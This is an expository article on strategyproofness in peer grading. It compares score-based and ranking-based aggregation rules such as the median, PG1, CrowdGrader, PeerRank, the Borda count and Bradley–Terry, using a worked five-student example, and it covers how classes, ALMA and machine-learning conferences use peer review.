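# Strategyproofness in peer grading: scores, rankings and the rules that combine them

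## How peer grading works and what reviewers stand to gain

In peer grading, the people who submit work also judge it. Students mark one another's exams, astronomers who want telescope time rank one another's proposals, and researchers who submit papers to a conference review other submissions. Participants may therefore be able to improve their own results by misjudging someone else's work. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys the large literature on this problem in economics and computer science, covering settings as different as course grades, loans to entrepreneurs and the election of a pope.

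### The procedure

An organiser, such as a teacher, observatory or conference committee, collects exams, proposals, papers or other work and sends each submission to a few of the participants to review. Everyone could read everything in a small group, but nobody has time for that in a class of several hundred.

Reviewers do not normally grade their own work. This removes the most obvious temptation, to inflate their own scores, but it can distort the result, as Olckers and Walsh point out. Suppose a woman and a man agree that her work is better, but she marks more generously than he does. She gives herself 9 and him 8, while he gives her 7 and himself 6. Without the self-assessments, she gets 7 and he gets 8, the reverse of the order they both believe is right.

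Next, the reviewers send in their reports. A score, or cardinal report, is a number or grade for one submission on a fixed scale, such as 8 out of 10. A ranking, or ordinal report, puts the submissions a reviewer has read in order, without showing how far apart they are. In some schemes, reviewers only nominate whoever they think deserves to win. Scores are much more common than rankings in teaching. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Success*, reviewed 122 studies of peer grading and found that 95 used numerical ratings and 17 used rankings.

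An aggregation rule then turns the reports into a result. The simplest rule averages each submission's scores. Others take the median (the middle score) or give some reviewers more weight. Finally, the organiser uses the result to hand out grades, telescope time or places on a programme. Software can run the assignment, collection and aggregation; *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) names CrowdGrader and Mechanical TA as examples.

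In this example, five students, A, B, C, D and E, each hand in one piece of work, and three classmates score each piece from 0 to 10. Every score in the table is honest, meaning it is the score the reviewer thinks the work deserves.

| Submission | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Score from D | Score from E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | own work | 9 | 8 | 7 | – | 8.00 |
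| B | – | own work | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.67 |
| C | 7 | – | own work | 6 | 6 | 6.33 |
| D | 5 | 4 | – | own work | 5 | 4.67 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 4 | – | own work | 3.33 |

Each row shows the scores a submission received, and each column shows the scores a reviewer gave. Averaging puts A's submission first, a third of a point ahead of B's, with the other three well behind. Honest reviewers can disagree. Only C and D read both leading submissions, and C prefers A's by 8 to 7 while D prefers B's by the same margin. If the teacher had asked for rankings, C would have written "A, B, E" and D "B, A, C".

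### Who uses it, and why

Teachers turned to peer grading largely because marking by staff is hard to sustain in a large class, and harder in an open online course that anyone may join. Paul and colleagues also list a benefit to students, who see other approaches to a problem they have just worked on. Part of the work that staff save is transferred to students, who now spend their own time marking.

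Astronomers had a similar problem with expert panels. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, receives around 1,700 proposals a year. Until 2019 it flew in panels of experts, each of whom read about 100 proposals. By the last of those rounds it needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, three times as many as at the start, and the travel was becoming expensive. In 2021 ALMA moved most of its proposals to peer grading, which astronomers call distributed peer review. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, describe how it works:

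- The lead investigator of each proposal names a member of the team as its reviewer.
- An algorithm sends each reviewer ten proposals that suit their expertise, and each proposal goes to ten reviewers.
- The reviewer ranks the ten from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) and writes comments on each.
- Reviewers may then read one another's anonymous comments and revise. They changed only 6.5% of the ranks at this stage.
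- ALMA combines the ranks into one list.

If a reviewer fails to submit their reviews, ALMA rejects that reviewer's own proposal, whatever its merit. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 reviews of 1,595 proposals under this system. Matching by expertise presumably makes reviews better informed, but it also tends to give reviewers the proposals most like their own.

Conferences in computer science have come to depend on their authors under heavier pressure. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, put the 2026 figure at 30,709, and report that the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) looks set to pass 60,000.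 The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

Volunteers no longer cover this load, so the large conferences have made reviewing a condition of submitting. For 2027, ICLR requires every submission to have at least one author who has registered to review three or more papers. A submission without one faces desk rejection (rejection without review). Anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six, and their papers may also be desk rejected if they do not finish their reviews. The registered reviewer must already have published at a recognised venue. A paper whose authors all lack that record is exempt, but each author may have only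 one such paper. The organisers introduced that limit because newcomers were arriving faster than experts. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee.

Other conferences have similar rules. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper they submitted, and anyone submitting four or more papers had to serve as a reviewer or in another organising role. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, say that reviewers who neglected their duty risked having all their papers rejected. The computer-vision conference CVPR went further in 2025 and required every qualified author to review. It also rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, as a penalty for "highly irresponsible" reviews. The organisers of ACL Rolling Review,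 which handles reviewing for conferences on language processing, cite this precedent with approval in *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. They run a compulsory scheme too, and in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* they told unhappy authors that the form for requesting a lighter load applied only to voluntary reviewing.

These penalties target missing or careless reviews. A thorough, well-written review that is deliberately too harsh is much harder to penalise, and compulsory reviewing gives more people the chance to write one about a competitor.

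A conference is more complicated than a class of five. Papers have several authors, authors submit several papers, some reviewers have submitted nothing, and a senior researcher usually weighs the reviews before the decision. Olckers and Walsh caution that the theoretical models match academic reviewing only where each author submits one solo-authored paper and also reviews.

### What the result is for

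Whether a false report can help a reviewer depends first on what the organiser produces from the reports. One option is an absolute grade, so if A's work earns 8.00, it keeps that grade however well everyone else does. Another is a ranking, in which nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. The organiser may instead select a fixed number of winners, in which case a tiny difference at the cut-off can determine who wins, but differences among the winners or among the losers have no effect.

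In practice an organiser often turns one of these into another. A teacher who gives the top mark to the best fifth of the class, whatever their scores, has converted absolute grades into a ranking with cut-offs. ALMA produces a ranked list, but teams have requested more than seven times the available observing time, so most proposals on it get none. Conferences need not fix the number of papers they accept, but their acceptance rates are similar. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025 and 25.7% in 2026, by the figures Arbuzov and colleagues use. ICML accepted 6,352 of 23,918 in 2026, or 26.6%, according to the Japanese research institute RIKEN AIP (2026). An author who sees those numbers has good reason to think that places are limited.

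### What reviewers want

Some reviewers want every final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think is right. Student A, for example, thinks C's work deserves a 7 and will be disappointed with a final grade of 6.33. Such a reviewer has no selfish interest in the outcome, but may still be tempted to exaggerate.

A second motive is wanting one's own work to do well, which may mean a high grade, a high place or a prize. A third is wanting other people's grades to be low. A competitive reviewer, who has this third motive, gains whenever a classmate's grade falls, even if their own grade stays the same. A student who will later compete with the rest of the class for a scholarship might have this motive. Real people mix these motives and have others. Olckers and Walsh observe that favouritism towards friends and relatives is common, although most models leave it out.

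Suppose student B cares only about B's own absolute grade. C, D and E determine that grade, which is 7.67. B reviews A, D and E, but nothing B writes about them changes B's own grade, so B has nothing to gain by lying. B also has no incentive to read carefully, which a teacher may find the bigger problem.

Now suppose the teacher offers a prize for the best work. B is in second place and is one of the three people scoring A. If B gives A a 7 instead of an honest 9, A's average drops from 8.00 to 7.33, and B wins with an unchanged 7.67. A curve that reserves the top grade for one student would let B gain in the same way.

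Reviewers differ in what they can gain by misreporting. E is last, does not review A, and cannot win the prize with any report. But if the teacher publishes a full ranking and E cares about rank, E can gain by giving D a 0 instead of an honest 5. This lowers D's average to 3.00 and moves E from fifth to fourth.

B and E would be manipulating here, which means making a false report because it brings the reviewer a better outcome than the true one. A rule is manipulable if some reviewer can gain this way in some situation, and strategyproof if no reviewer ever can. Whether a rule is strategyproof always depends on which motive we assume reviewers have.

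Changing the form of the report does not by itself remove the temptation to misreport. In the smallest case that Olckers and Walsh discuss, people nominate one another for a single prize. Two of them tie with two nominations each, and one of them can win outright by withholding a nomination from the other. Rankings carry the same risk. Arbuzov and colleagues want conference authors to rank short summaries of one another's papers, but they concede that an author whose own paper is competing can gain by ranking the others low.

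Absolute grades can sometimes be manipulated too, even when a reviewer cares only about their own grade. Some aggregation rules give more weight to reviewers who agree with their colleagues. B and C both score A's work, so B's score for A can make C look more or less reliable under such a rule, which changes how much C's 7 counts towards B's own grade. Some teachers also give students credit for reviewing, based on how close their scores are to the consensus. A student who wants that credit has a reason to submit the scores they expect others to give.

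Students can also collude by all giving one another full marks, which earns them perfect grades for both their work and their reviewing without reading anything. In the class that *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) examines, the share of students giving maximum grades rose to 60% by the thirteenth assignment, though easy homework or laziness could explain this without any collusion.

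## How scores and rankings are combined

The simplest aggregation rules evaluate each submission using only the scores it received. More elaborate rules also use the scores its reviewers gave to other work, since those can show which reviewers mark harshly or erratically. The two kinds of rules put different students first when applied to the five students' scores above.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

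Write zᵢⱼ for the score that reviewer j gives submission i, and nᵢ for the number of reviewers who score it. The mean is

mean(i) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

The mean gives the averages in the students' table, which put A ahead of B. The median is the middle score, or the point halfway between the two middle scores when the number of scores is even. A received 7, 8 and 9, while B received 7, 8 and 8, so both have a median of 8. C has a median of 6, D has 5 and E has 3. A led under the mean only because student B gave A's work a 9, which counts no more than an 8 under the median.

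Whether the mean or the median is more accurate depends on the kind of errors honest reviewers make. Suppose their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so that small errors are common and large ones very rare. With three scores, the mean is then more accurate, because the median's variance, a measure of how widely it scatters around the true score, is about 35% larger. But the median is safer if a reviewer occasionally makes a very large error. If D means to give A a 7 but types 1, A's mean falls from 8 to 6, while the median stays at 8.

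Extreme scores can occur without malice. In *CrowdGrader*, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013) describe programming classes in which students sometimes could not run a classmate's code on their own machines. At first, these students had to enter a grade to earn credit for the review, and they entered very low ones. The researchers concluded from an informal analysis that this was the largest source of disagreement between reviewers. They solved the problem by letting students decline a submission, which is a better remedy than any choice of average.

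A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that discards the k highest and k lowest scores and averages the rest. With scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 8, while dropping one score at each end gives 7.67. With only three scores, dropping one at each end leaves the median, so the students' grades would again be 8, 8, 6, 5 and 3. A one-sided version that drops only the lowest score gives A 8.5, B 8, C 6.5, D 5 and E 3.5, which restores A's lead but raises everybody's grade.

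### What Coursera and edX use

Both of these course platforms take the median score for each part of an assignment and add up the medians. edX's *How are peer assessment scores calculated* gives an example in which three peers score a response for ideas, content and grammar. The medians are 8, 8 and 4, so the final score is 20 out of 25. The peers' totals are 21, 20 and 21, so the median of the totals would have been 21. If a staff member grades the response, that grade replaces the peers' scores.

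Coursera follows the same procedure, and so does the German platform openHPI, which says it uses the median to avoid outliers. However, Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* (2024) describes a system in which AI grades some written submissions, leaving no peer scores to combine. In its trial, the AI graded about 300,000 submissions, and 7% of learners switched back to peer grading.

Open edX, the software behind edX, also lets other institutions run their own courses. Its *ORA Feature Summary* recommends three reviewers per submission, as in the five-student example. A group of Spanish universities wanted averages, and their request led to a proposal on the Open edX wiki. The developer mariajgrimaldi (2024) then added the mean as an option in the code change *feat: implement grading strategies for peer evaluations*, but the median remains the default. The code rounds the mean up to a whole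 number, so with a single criterion A and B would also tie at 8 under the mean.

Some other teaching software averages grades by default. Pacific Lutheran University's *How do I grade a peer review assignment?* explains that Sakai averages the reviewers' grades. Moodle takes a weighted mean, in which a teacher's assessment can count for more than a student's.

### Correcting for harsh reviewers

Neither a mean nor a median allows for the fact that one student may have drawn three harsh reviewers and another three generous ones. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, proposed a statistical model, PG1, that does. (A MOOC is a massive open online course.) Under PG1, every score has three components:

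zᵢⱼ = sᵢ + bⱼ + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/τⱼ

Here sᵢ is the submission's true score. The bias bⱼ is the number of points by which reviewer j tends to mark high or low, and the reliability τⱼ is large when j's scores vary little after the bias is removed. Only zᵢⱼ is observable, so PG1 also needs priors, which are assumptions about what values are plausible before any scores arrive. It assumes that true scores are normally distributed around a class average μ₀ with variance 1/γ₀, and that biases are normally distributed around zero. Reliabilities follow a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.

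These estimates depend on each other, since we can't tell how harsh D is without knowing what the submissions D marked were worth, which we are also trying to estimate, partly from D's marks. Piech and colleagues mainly used Gibbs sampling, which draws a value for each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others, and averages the draws over hundreds of rounds. A faster method, expectation-maximisation, gave nearly the same answers in seven seconds instead of five minutes.

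The five-student example needs only a simple version, in which everyone is equally reliable, biases average out to zero, and there are no other priors. The best-fitting biases are then +0.31 for A, +0.04 for B, −0.05 for C, −0.42 for D and +0.13 for E. D is the harshest reviewer, and correcting for this helps raise A's score to 8.15 and B's to 7.78. D also marked C, but C's score stays at 6.33 because its other reviewers' biases offset D's. The scores for D's and E's work, which D did not mark, fall to 4.51 and 3.24. But nearly all of D's apparent harshness comes from a single score, the 7 for A. Three scores are weak evidence of whether a reviewer is harsh in general, so PG1's prior pulls each estimated bias towards zero.

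### Giving reliable reviewers more weight

Once the biases are known, the remaining question is how much each reviewer's score should count. Take two unbiased reviewers whose errors are unrelated and have variances v₁ and v₂. If the first gets weight a and the second 1 − a, the variance of the combined score is a²v₁ + (1 − a)²v₂. This is smallest when av₁ = (1 − a)v₂, so each weight should be proportional to 1/v, the reviewer's reliability. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is then 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a plain average. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky prove the same for any number of reviewers. Combined with the correction for bias, it gives the reliability-weighted average:

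ŝᵢ = Σⱼ τⱼ(zᵢⱼ − bⱼ) / Σⱼ τⱼ

As Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, show, a weighted average of this kind minimises the expected squared error if PG1 is correct. The full PG1 estimate also treats the class average as one more opinion:

ŝᵢ = [γ₀μ₀ + Σⱼ τⱼ(zᵢⱼ − bⱼ)] / [γ₀ + Σⱼ τⱼ]

The average score in the five-student example is 6. If true scores have a variance of 4 and each reviewer's noise has a variance of 1, then, ignoring biases, A's 8.00 becomes 7.85 and E's 3.33 becomes 3.54. Moving scores toward the class average reduces error on average, but a student with excellent work may reasonably object to losing marks because the rest of the class did worse.

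Piech and colleagues added two variants. In PG2, a reviewer's bias on one assignment is centred on their bias on the previous one, so evidence about that bias accumulates over a course. In PG3, the variance of a reviewer's noise is 1/(θ₁sⱼ + θ₀), where sⱼ is the true score of that reviewer's own work and the two θs are constants for the whole class, so the model treats students who do better work as more reliable reviewers. The researchers had noticed that students' own grades were correlated from one assignment to the next. They could have used this to predict scores more accurately, but chose not to so that a student's earlier grades would not affect their score on a new assignment.

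The researchers tested the models on 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a Coursera course on human-computer interaction. They developed the models on the first run and held back the second. Each student marked five submissions per assignment, including one that staff had also graded. These staff-graded submissions received about 160 student scores each. The researchers repeatedly drew four of a submission's scores at random, combined them, and measured how far the result was from the average of all its student scores. The errors below are root-mean-square errors (a typical error that counts large misses heavily), in percentage points.

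| Rule | What it adds | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | – | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| PG1, bias only | Reviewers differ in harshness | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| PG1 | Reviewers also differ in reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| PG2 | Bias carries over between assignments | 5.40 | 4.75 |
| PG3 | Reliability depends on the reviewer's own grade | 5.30 | 4.73 |

In the second run, the share of simulated grades within ten points of the target rose from 88% under the median to 97% under PG3. Piech and colleagues attribute 95% of the improvement to estimating bias. That slightly overstates the effect of estimating bias, because the bias-only model also replaced the median with an average and pulled scores towards the class mean. The target was the students' consensus, not the staff grade, so the test could not detect an error that most students shared.

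Modelling reviewers' reliability hardly helped. Even with artificial data that followed PG1 exactly, it made a notable difference only if each student marked more than ten submissions. Four or five scores are too few to tell whether a reviewer was careless or just unlucky.

Later evidence makes the approach look less dependable. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) found that it did no better than simple baselines in a university course. Scatter in the students' scores caused more error than bias did, so correcting for bias removed the smaller problem. PG1 also treats each reviewer's bias as a fixed number of points, so it cannot represent bias that changes with the quality of the work. In the Coursera data, the strongest students marked the weakest work down and the weakest students marked the best work up.

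### CrowdGrader and agreement between reviewers

Many systems estimate reviewers' reliability from the reviews themselves. Paul and colleagues counted 27 studies that weight reviewers by agreement with their peers and 22 that use reputation, such as a reviewer's past record. Another 21 test reviewers on samples with known scores, and 11 use authors' ratings of the reviews they received. No single method performed best in every case.

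CrowdGrader's algorithm, which de Alfaro and Shavlovsky named "vancouver", relies on agreement. It works as follows:

1. Give every reviewer the same variance.
2. For each score a reviewer gave, estimate what the submission deserves from the other reviewers' scores, weighting each by 1/variance.
3. Estimate each reviewer's variance from the squared gaps between their scores and those estimates. When setting the weight of a reviewer's score for one submission, leave out the gap on that same submission.
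4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then take the weighted averages as grades.

One round on the five students' scores changes the winner. D gave A's work a 7, while the other two reviewers averaged 8.5. But D was within half a point of the others on B's work and on C's, so D's variance for judging A is only 0.25. D's 7 therefore gets a weight of 4, compared with 1.6 for B's 9 and 1 for C's 8, and A's grade drops to 7.64. B's work takes the lead with 7.71 and keeps it after a second round. Two scores are little evidence for giving D so much weight.

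De Alfaro and Shavlovsky tested the algorithm in simulations that matched its assumptions, with 50 students who each reviewed six submissions. In one setting, the correlation between true and estimated quality rose from 0.82 under plain averaging to 0.99. Results in real classes were mixed. The correlation with control grades from an instructor or another expert rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in an Android class and from 0.85 to 0.87 in a Java class, but fell from 0.75 to 0.69 and from 0.84 to 0.80 in two C++ assignments.

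The researchers blame code that would not run on some reviewers' computers. A student who cannot run one classmate's program may still review the next one well, so the failure is weak evidence of the student's reliability. Students in the C++ class who worked in groups had each handed in the same solution, so their grades should have matched. Compared with averaging, the algorithm brought the paired grades closer together in three of four assignments and pushed them further apart in the fourth.

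A more basic weakness, which Paul and colleagues also note, is that weighting by agreement can discount a reviewer who is right when most others are wrong. If only one of three students spots the flaw in a proof, that student looks like the unreliable one.

### PeerRank

The quality of a reviewer's own work is another indication of their competence. PG3 uses it cautiously, with two constants determined by the data. Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, bases the weights entirely on it, so a reviewer whose work earns twice the grade counts for twice as much. This is again circular, because the grades depend on weights that are themselves the grades. Google's PageRank has the same structure, since it ranks pages by the ranks of the pages that link to them.

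Walsh puts grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and lets all m participants grade everyone, themselves included, though self-grading is optional. Each grade Xᵢ starts as a plain average. The rule then updates it repeatedly:

new Xᵢ = (1 − α)Xᵢ + α · (Σⱼ Xⱼzᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Xⱼ)

The fraction is the average of i's scores, weighted by the reviewers' current grades. The number α, between 0 and 1, mainly affects how quickly the grades settle. When they stop changing, the new Xᵢ equals the old one, α cancels, and what remains is

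Σⱼ zᵢⱼXⱼ = λXᵢ for every i, where λ = Σⱼ Xⱼ

The final grades are an eigenvector of the table of scores, so multiplying the table by the list of grades gives the same list scaled by the constant λ.

In the five-student example, each sum covers only the three people who read the submission. On the ten-point scale, the grades converge to A 8.16, B 7.55, C 6.51, D 4.60 and E 3.29. A's lead over B nearly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.61, because A's highest score came from B, whose own work is strong, and A's lowest came from D, whose work is weak. B's lowest score, a 7, came from C, while B's 8s came from D and E, whose work is weaker than C's.

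Walsh illustrates the rule's strength with a class of students who are either good or bad reviewers. The good students give 1 to each other and 0 to the bad ones, while the bad students give 1 to everybody. According to Walsh, the good students keep their grade of 1 and the bad students sink to 0. However, the bad students sink to 0 only if the good students are at least as numerous. With six bad students out of ten, the same equations settle at a grade of one third for each bad student, because the grades they give each other have enough combined weight to keep them above 0.

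Walsh acknowledges that PeerRank also has some odd properties. The scores a student gives others can change that student's own grade. A higher score can even lower the grade of the student who receives it, because it also changes how much weight each reviewer's scores carry.

A generalised version adds a bonus for accurate reviewing:

new Xᵢ = (1 − α − β)Xᵢ + α · (weighted average as before) + (β/m) Σⱼ (1 − |zⱼᵢ − Xⱼ|)

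The last sum compares the scores that student i gave with the final grades of those submissions. In Walsh's simulations, this version had at most half the error of averaging, with as few as five students. But the simulated reviewers fitted the rule perfectly, since a student with a grade of 72% marked each question correctly with a probability of 0.72. They also marked too low on average. The student with 72% would give a script worth 6 out of 10 an average of 6 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.28 = 5.44. Walsh set α and β equal, which puts each final grade halfway between the weighted average and the student's reviewing score. Because reviewing scores are usually high, this bonus raises grades that were too low. Some of the gain over averaging probably comes from this increase rather than from the weighting.

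### Adding up rankings

Suppose the teacher had asked for rankings and each student had simply put their three submissions in the order of their scores:

| Reviewer | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D | E |
| B | A | D | E |
| C | A | B | E |
| D | B | A | C |
| E | B | C | D |

The points in the table are those of the Borda count, which the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections. A submission gets one point for every submission ranked below it, summed over reviewers:

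Borda(i) = Σⱼ (number of submissions that reviewer j ranks below i)

The Borda count gives A and B 5 points each, C 3, D 2 and E 0. It therefore ties A and B, as the median does, while the mean puts A first. The Borda count loses A's lead because rankings don't record how far apart the scores are. Student B scored A's work five points above D's, and student C scored it one point above B's, but each gap counts as one step in a ranking. Rankings also remove the effect of a reviewer's harshness, since D could take two points off every score without changing the ranking. The debate over scores and rankings is mainly about whether this benefit is worth the lost information.

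Each reviewer in a class sees a different handful of submissions, unlike voters in an election, who usually rank the same candidates. A submission that happens to be reviewed alongside excellent work will therefore collect fewer Borda points. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, consider the Borda count unsuitable for peer grading partly for this reason and partly because it treats all reviewers as equally reliable, so they use probability models instead.

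### The Bradley–Terry model and its relatives

The Bradley–Terry model gives each submission a quality sᵢ and treats a ranking as a set of pairwise comparisons. The probability that a reviewer puts i above j is

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal submissions each have a 50% chance of coming out on top. A gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Close calls thus go wrong often and obvious ones rarely, which seems a sensible description of honest error. The likelihood of a set of qualities is the product of these probabilities over every comparison anyone made:

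L(s) = Π P(i above j), over all reviewers and all pairs that they ranked i above j

A ranking of three submissions contains three pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of ten, as at ALMA, contains 45. The model treats these comparisons as independent, even though a single ranking cannot contain a contradiction such as A above B, B above E and E above A.

The usual next step is to choose the qualities that maximize the likelihood L, but no maximum exists here because A and B beat C, D and E every time they met, so raising both their qualities always increases L. Raman and Joachims avoid this problem with a prior in which each quality comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. The most probable qualities are then 2.14 for B, 2.05 for A, 0.19 for C, −1.30 for D and −3.08 for E.

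A and B each won five comparisons and lost one, but B is now slightly ahead because it faced stronger opponents. B beat C, the third-best submission, twice and E once, while A beat C once and E twice. The model gives B only a 52% chance of beating A the next time someone compares them. The qualities have no natural scale, so the teacher would still have to decide what mark a 2.14 deserves.

Two related models work with whole rankings. The Mallows model starts from a single true order and makes a reviewer's ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses:

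P(ranking) = exp(−number of reversed pairs) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this form, a reviewer with three submissions gets the whole order right 49% of the time. The model penalises reversing two nearly equal submissions as heavily as reversing a brilliant one and a poor one, so Raman and Joachims also developed a version that weights each reversal by the difference in quality. Finding the most probable order is computationally hard for large classes. One of their shortcuts is to add up each submission's ranks, which is much like the Borda count. In the five-student example, the orders A, B, C, D, E and B, A, C, D, E each contradict one of the fifteen comparisons, so the Mallows model leaves A and B tied.

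The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. Each submission has a positive weight w, and the reviewer picks the best, then the best of the rest, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The probability of C's ranking is therefore

P(A, B, E) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_E) × w_B / (w_B + w_E)

### Honest error and deliberate error

On the same fifteen honest judgements, the main rules give these results:

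| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.00 | 7.67 | 6.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 | A |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Tie |
| Bias-corrected mean | 8.15 | 7.78 | 6.33 | 4.51 | 3.24 | A |
| CrowdGrader, one round | 7.64 | 7.71 | 6.45 | 4.88 | 3.47 | B |
| PeerRank | 8.16 | 7.55 | 6.51 | 4.60 | 3.29 | A |
| Borda count | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| Bradley–Terry, with prior | 2.05 | 2.14 | 0.19 | −1.30 | −3.08 | B |

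The rules all give the same third, fourth and fifth places. The order of the top two depends more on the choice of rule than on anything the reviewers wrote, which is a concern if there is only one prize. Two reviewers disagree about A and B, and the few other scores come from people who read only one of them, so no statistical method can settle which deserves the prize.

All the models behind these rules treat a wrong report as unintentional. PG1 attributes it to a general habit of harshness or to random noise, PeerRank to limited ability, and Bradley–Terry to the difficulty of telling similar submissions apart. Unintentional errors tend to cancel out as more reviewers take part, but lies may not, because a reviewer can choose whose grade to lower. A reviewer who grades four classmates honestly and marks one rival down has a small average bias, so PG1 attributes the low score mostly to random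 noise.

Walsh lists intentional bias among the problems that PeerRank should address. In one simulation, Walsh raised or lowered peer marks by up to 25%, partly to imitate students who collude, and the error stayed within 5% of the total marks. But the simulation shifts the whole class's marks in the same direction, and no student targets a rival. Chakraborty and colleagues group the work of Piech, of Raman and Joachims, and of de Alfaro and Shavlovsky as research that leaves out strategic motives. Their own model keeps PG1's equation for scores but has each reviewer choose the bias, possibly to hurt competitors.

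## Scores or rankings: the arguments on each side

Most peer-grading schemes collect scores, but some researchers distrust the scores that untrained reviewers give and would rather collect rankings. Shah, Bradley and colleagues argued for rankings in *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs* (2013). In 2019, one of them, Nihar Shah, helped prove that scores can outperform rankings even when every reviewer uses a different scale. The two positions are compatible because scores can contain more information than rankings even if untrained reviewers report rankings more reliably.

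### Why ask for rankings

Comparing two essays is probably easier than scoring one. A student who has never marked anything may not know whether an essay deserves a 6 or a 7, but can often tell which of two essays is better. Raman and Joachims base their case for rankings on earlier research, partly in psychology, that supports this. Dery (2024), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, cites a finding that assessors who rank work are 10% more reliable than assessors who rate it. Dery also notes that people often find it hard to order more than seven items, so the advantage may shrink for longer lists, such as the ten items that ALMA's reviewers have to order.

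Reviewers also use the same scale in different ways, which is called miscalibration. A student's idea of a B+ may depend on which university they come from, and the step from A to A+ may be larger or smaller than the step from C to C+. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a worse case, in which one reviewer's 2 means the same as another's 1, but the first reviewer's 3 means the same as the other's 9. PG1's fixed correction for each reviewer cannot repair this mismatch. Even a simple correction may need more scores than each reviewer gives. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Rankings avoid the problem, because a reviewer's ranking is the same on any scale that gives better work a higher score.

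The last argument is about incentives. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2015), in *Aggregating Partial Rankings with Applications to Peer Grading*, worry that students will give everybody low scores to improve their own relative position. Nobody can do that with a ranking, because something has to come first. Under the Borda count, student B in the five-student example always hands out 2, 1 and 0 points. B can still put the strongest rival last, so a ranking limits the harm a dishonest grader can do but doesn't prevent it.

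### A classroom comparison

Raman and Joachims compared scores and rankings in a class of about 170 students, who worked on projects in 44 groups. Each student individually marked some of the posters and some of the final reports on a ten-point scale, knowing that part of their own grade depended on the quality of their reviewing. The researchers then reduced the scores to the order they implied, including ties, and examined how much accuracy was lost.

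They measured error as the percentage of pairs that a method put in the opposite order from the staff. A random order has an expected error of 50%.

| | Posters | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 42 | 44 |
| Student reviews per submission | 23.7 | 13.3 |
| Average score from students | 8.16 | 8.20 |
| Average score from teaching assistants | 7.46 | 7.59 |
| Error of most peer-grading methods | 20–30% | 20–30% |
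| Error of a single teaching assistant | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| Error of one assistant judged against another | 47.5% | 34.0% |

The researchers detected no loss in performance from using rankings instead of scores. On the posters, the methods did not differ significantly. On the reports, the methods based on the Mallows model did better than PG1, although a plain average of the scores also did surprisingly well. The margins of error were large, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

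The staff's grades are a weak benchmark. Two teaching assistants agreed on the order of the posters barely more often than chance would predict, perhaps because group members took turns presenting and the assistants saw different people. The 22% error for a single assistant is also misleadingly low, because whoever set the final grades had already read the assistants' grades.

Nobody in this experiment ranked anything, so we can't learn from it whether people rank more reliably than they score. Raman and Joachims expect that asking for rankings directly might work even better, because students would no longer have to worry about what a 7 means. The error measure also covers only order, so scores could get no credit for getting the level of the work right. In this class they got it wrong, as the students marked 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the assistants.

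The researchers also added ten simulated "lazy" reviewers who gave random scores, and checked whether each method placed them among the 20 least reliable. The Mallows methods caught all ten on the posters and 70–80% on the reports, while PG1 caught significantly fewer than most of the ranking methods. However, reviewers who score at random are fairly easy to detect compared with one who misjudges only a single rival.

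### How many papers each student must rank

Suppose each of n students ranks k papers, and each paper goes to k students. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the Borda count will put some pairs of papers in the wrong order, because some papers are ranked against stronger papers than others are.

Recovering the true order with certainty would require each student to rank many papers. If two papers are adjacent in the true order and no student ranks both, they could swap places without changing anybody's ranking. At least one student must therefore rank both papers in each pair. If each student ranks k of the n papers and each paper is ranked by k students, a paper is compared with at most k(k − 1) others. So k(k − 1) must be at least n − 1, and in a class of 1,000 each student would have to rank at least 33 papers.

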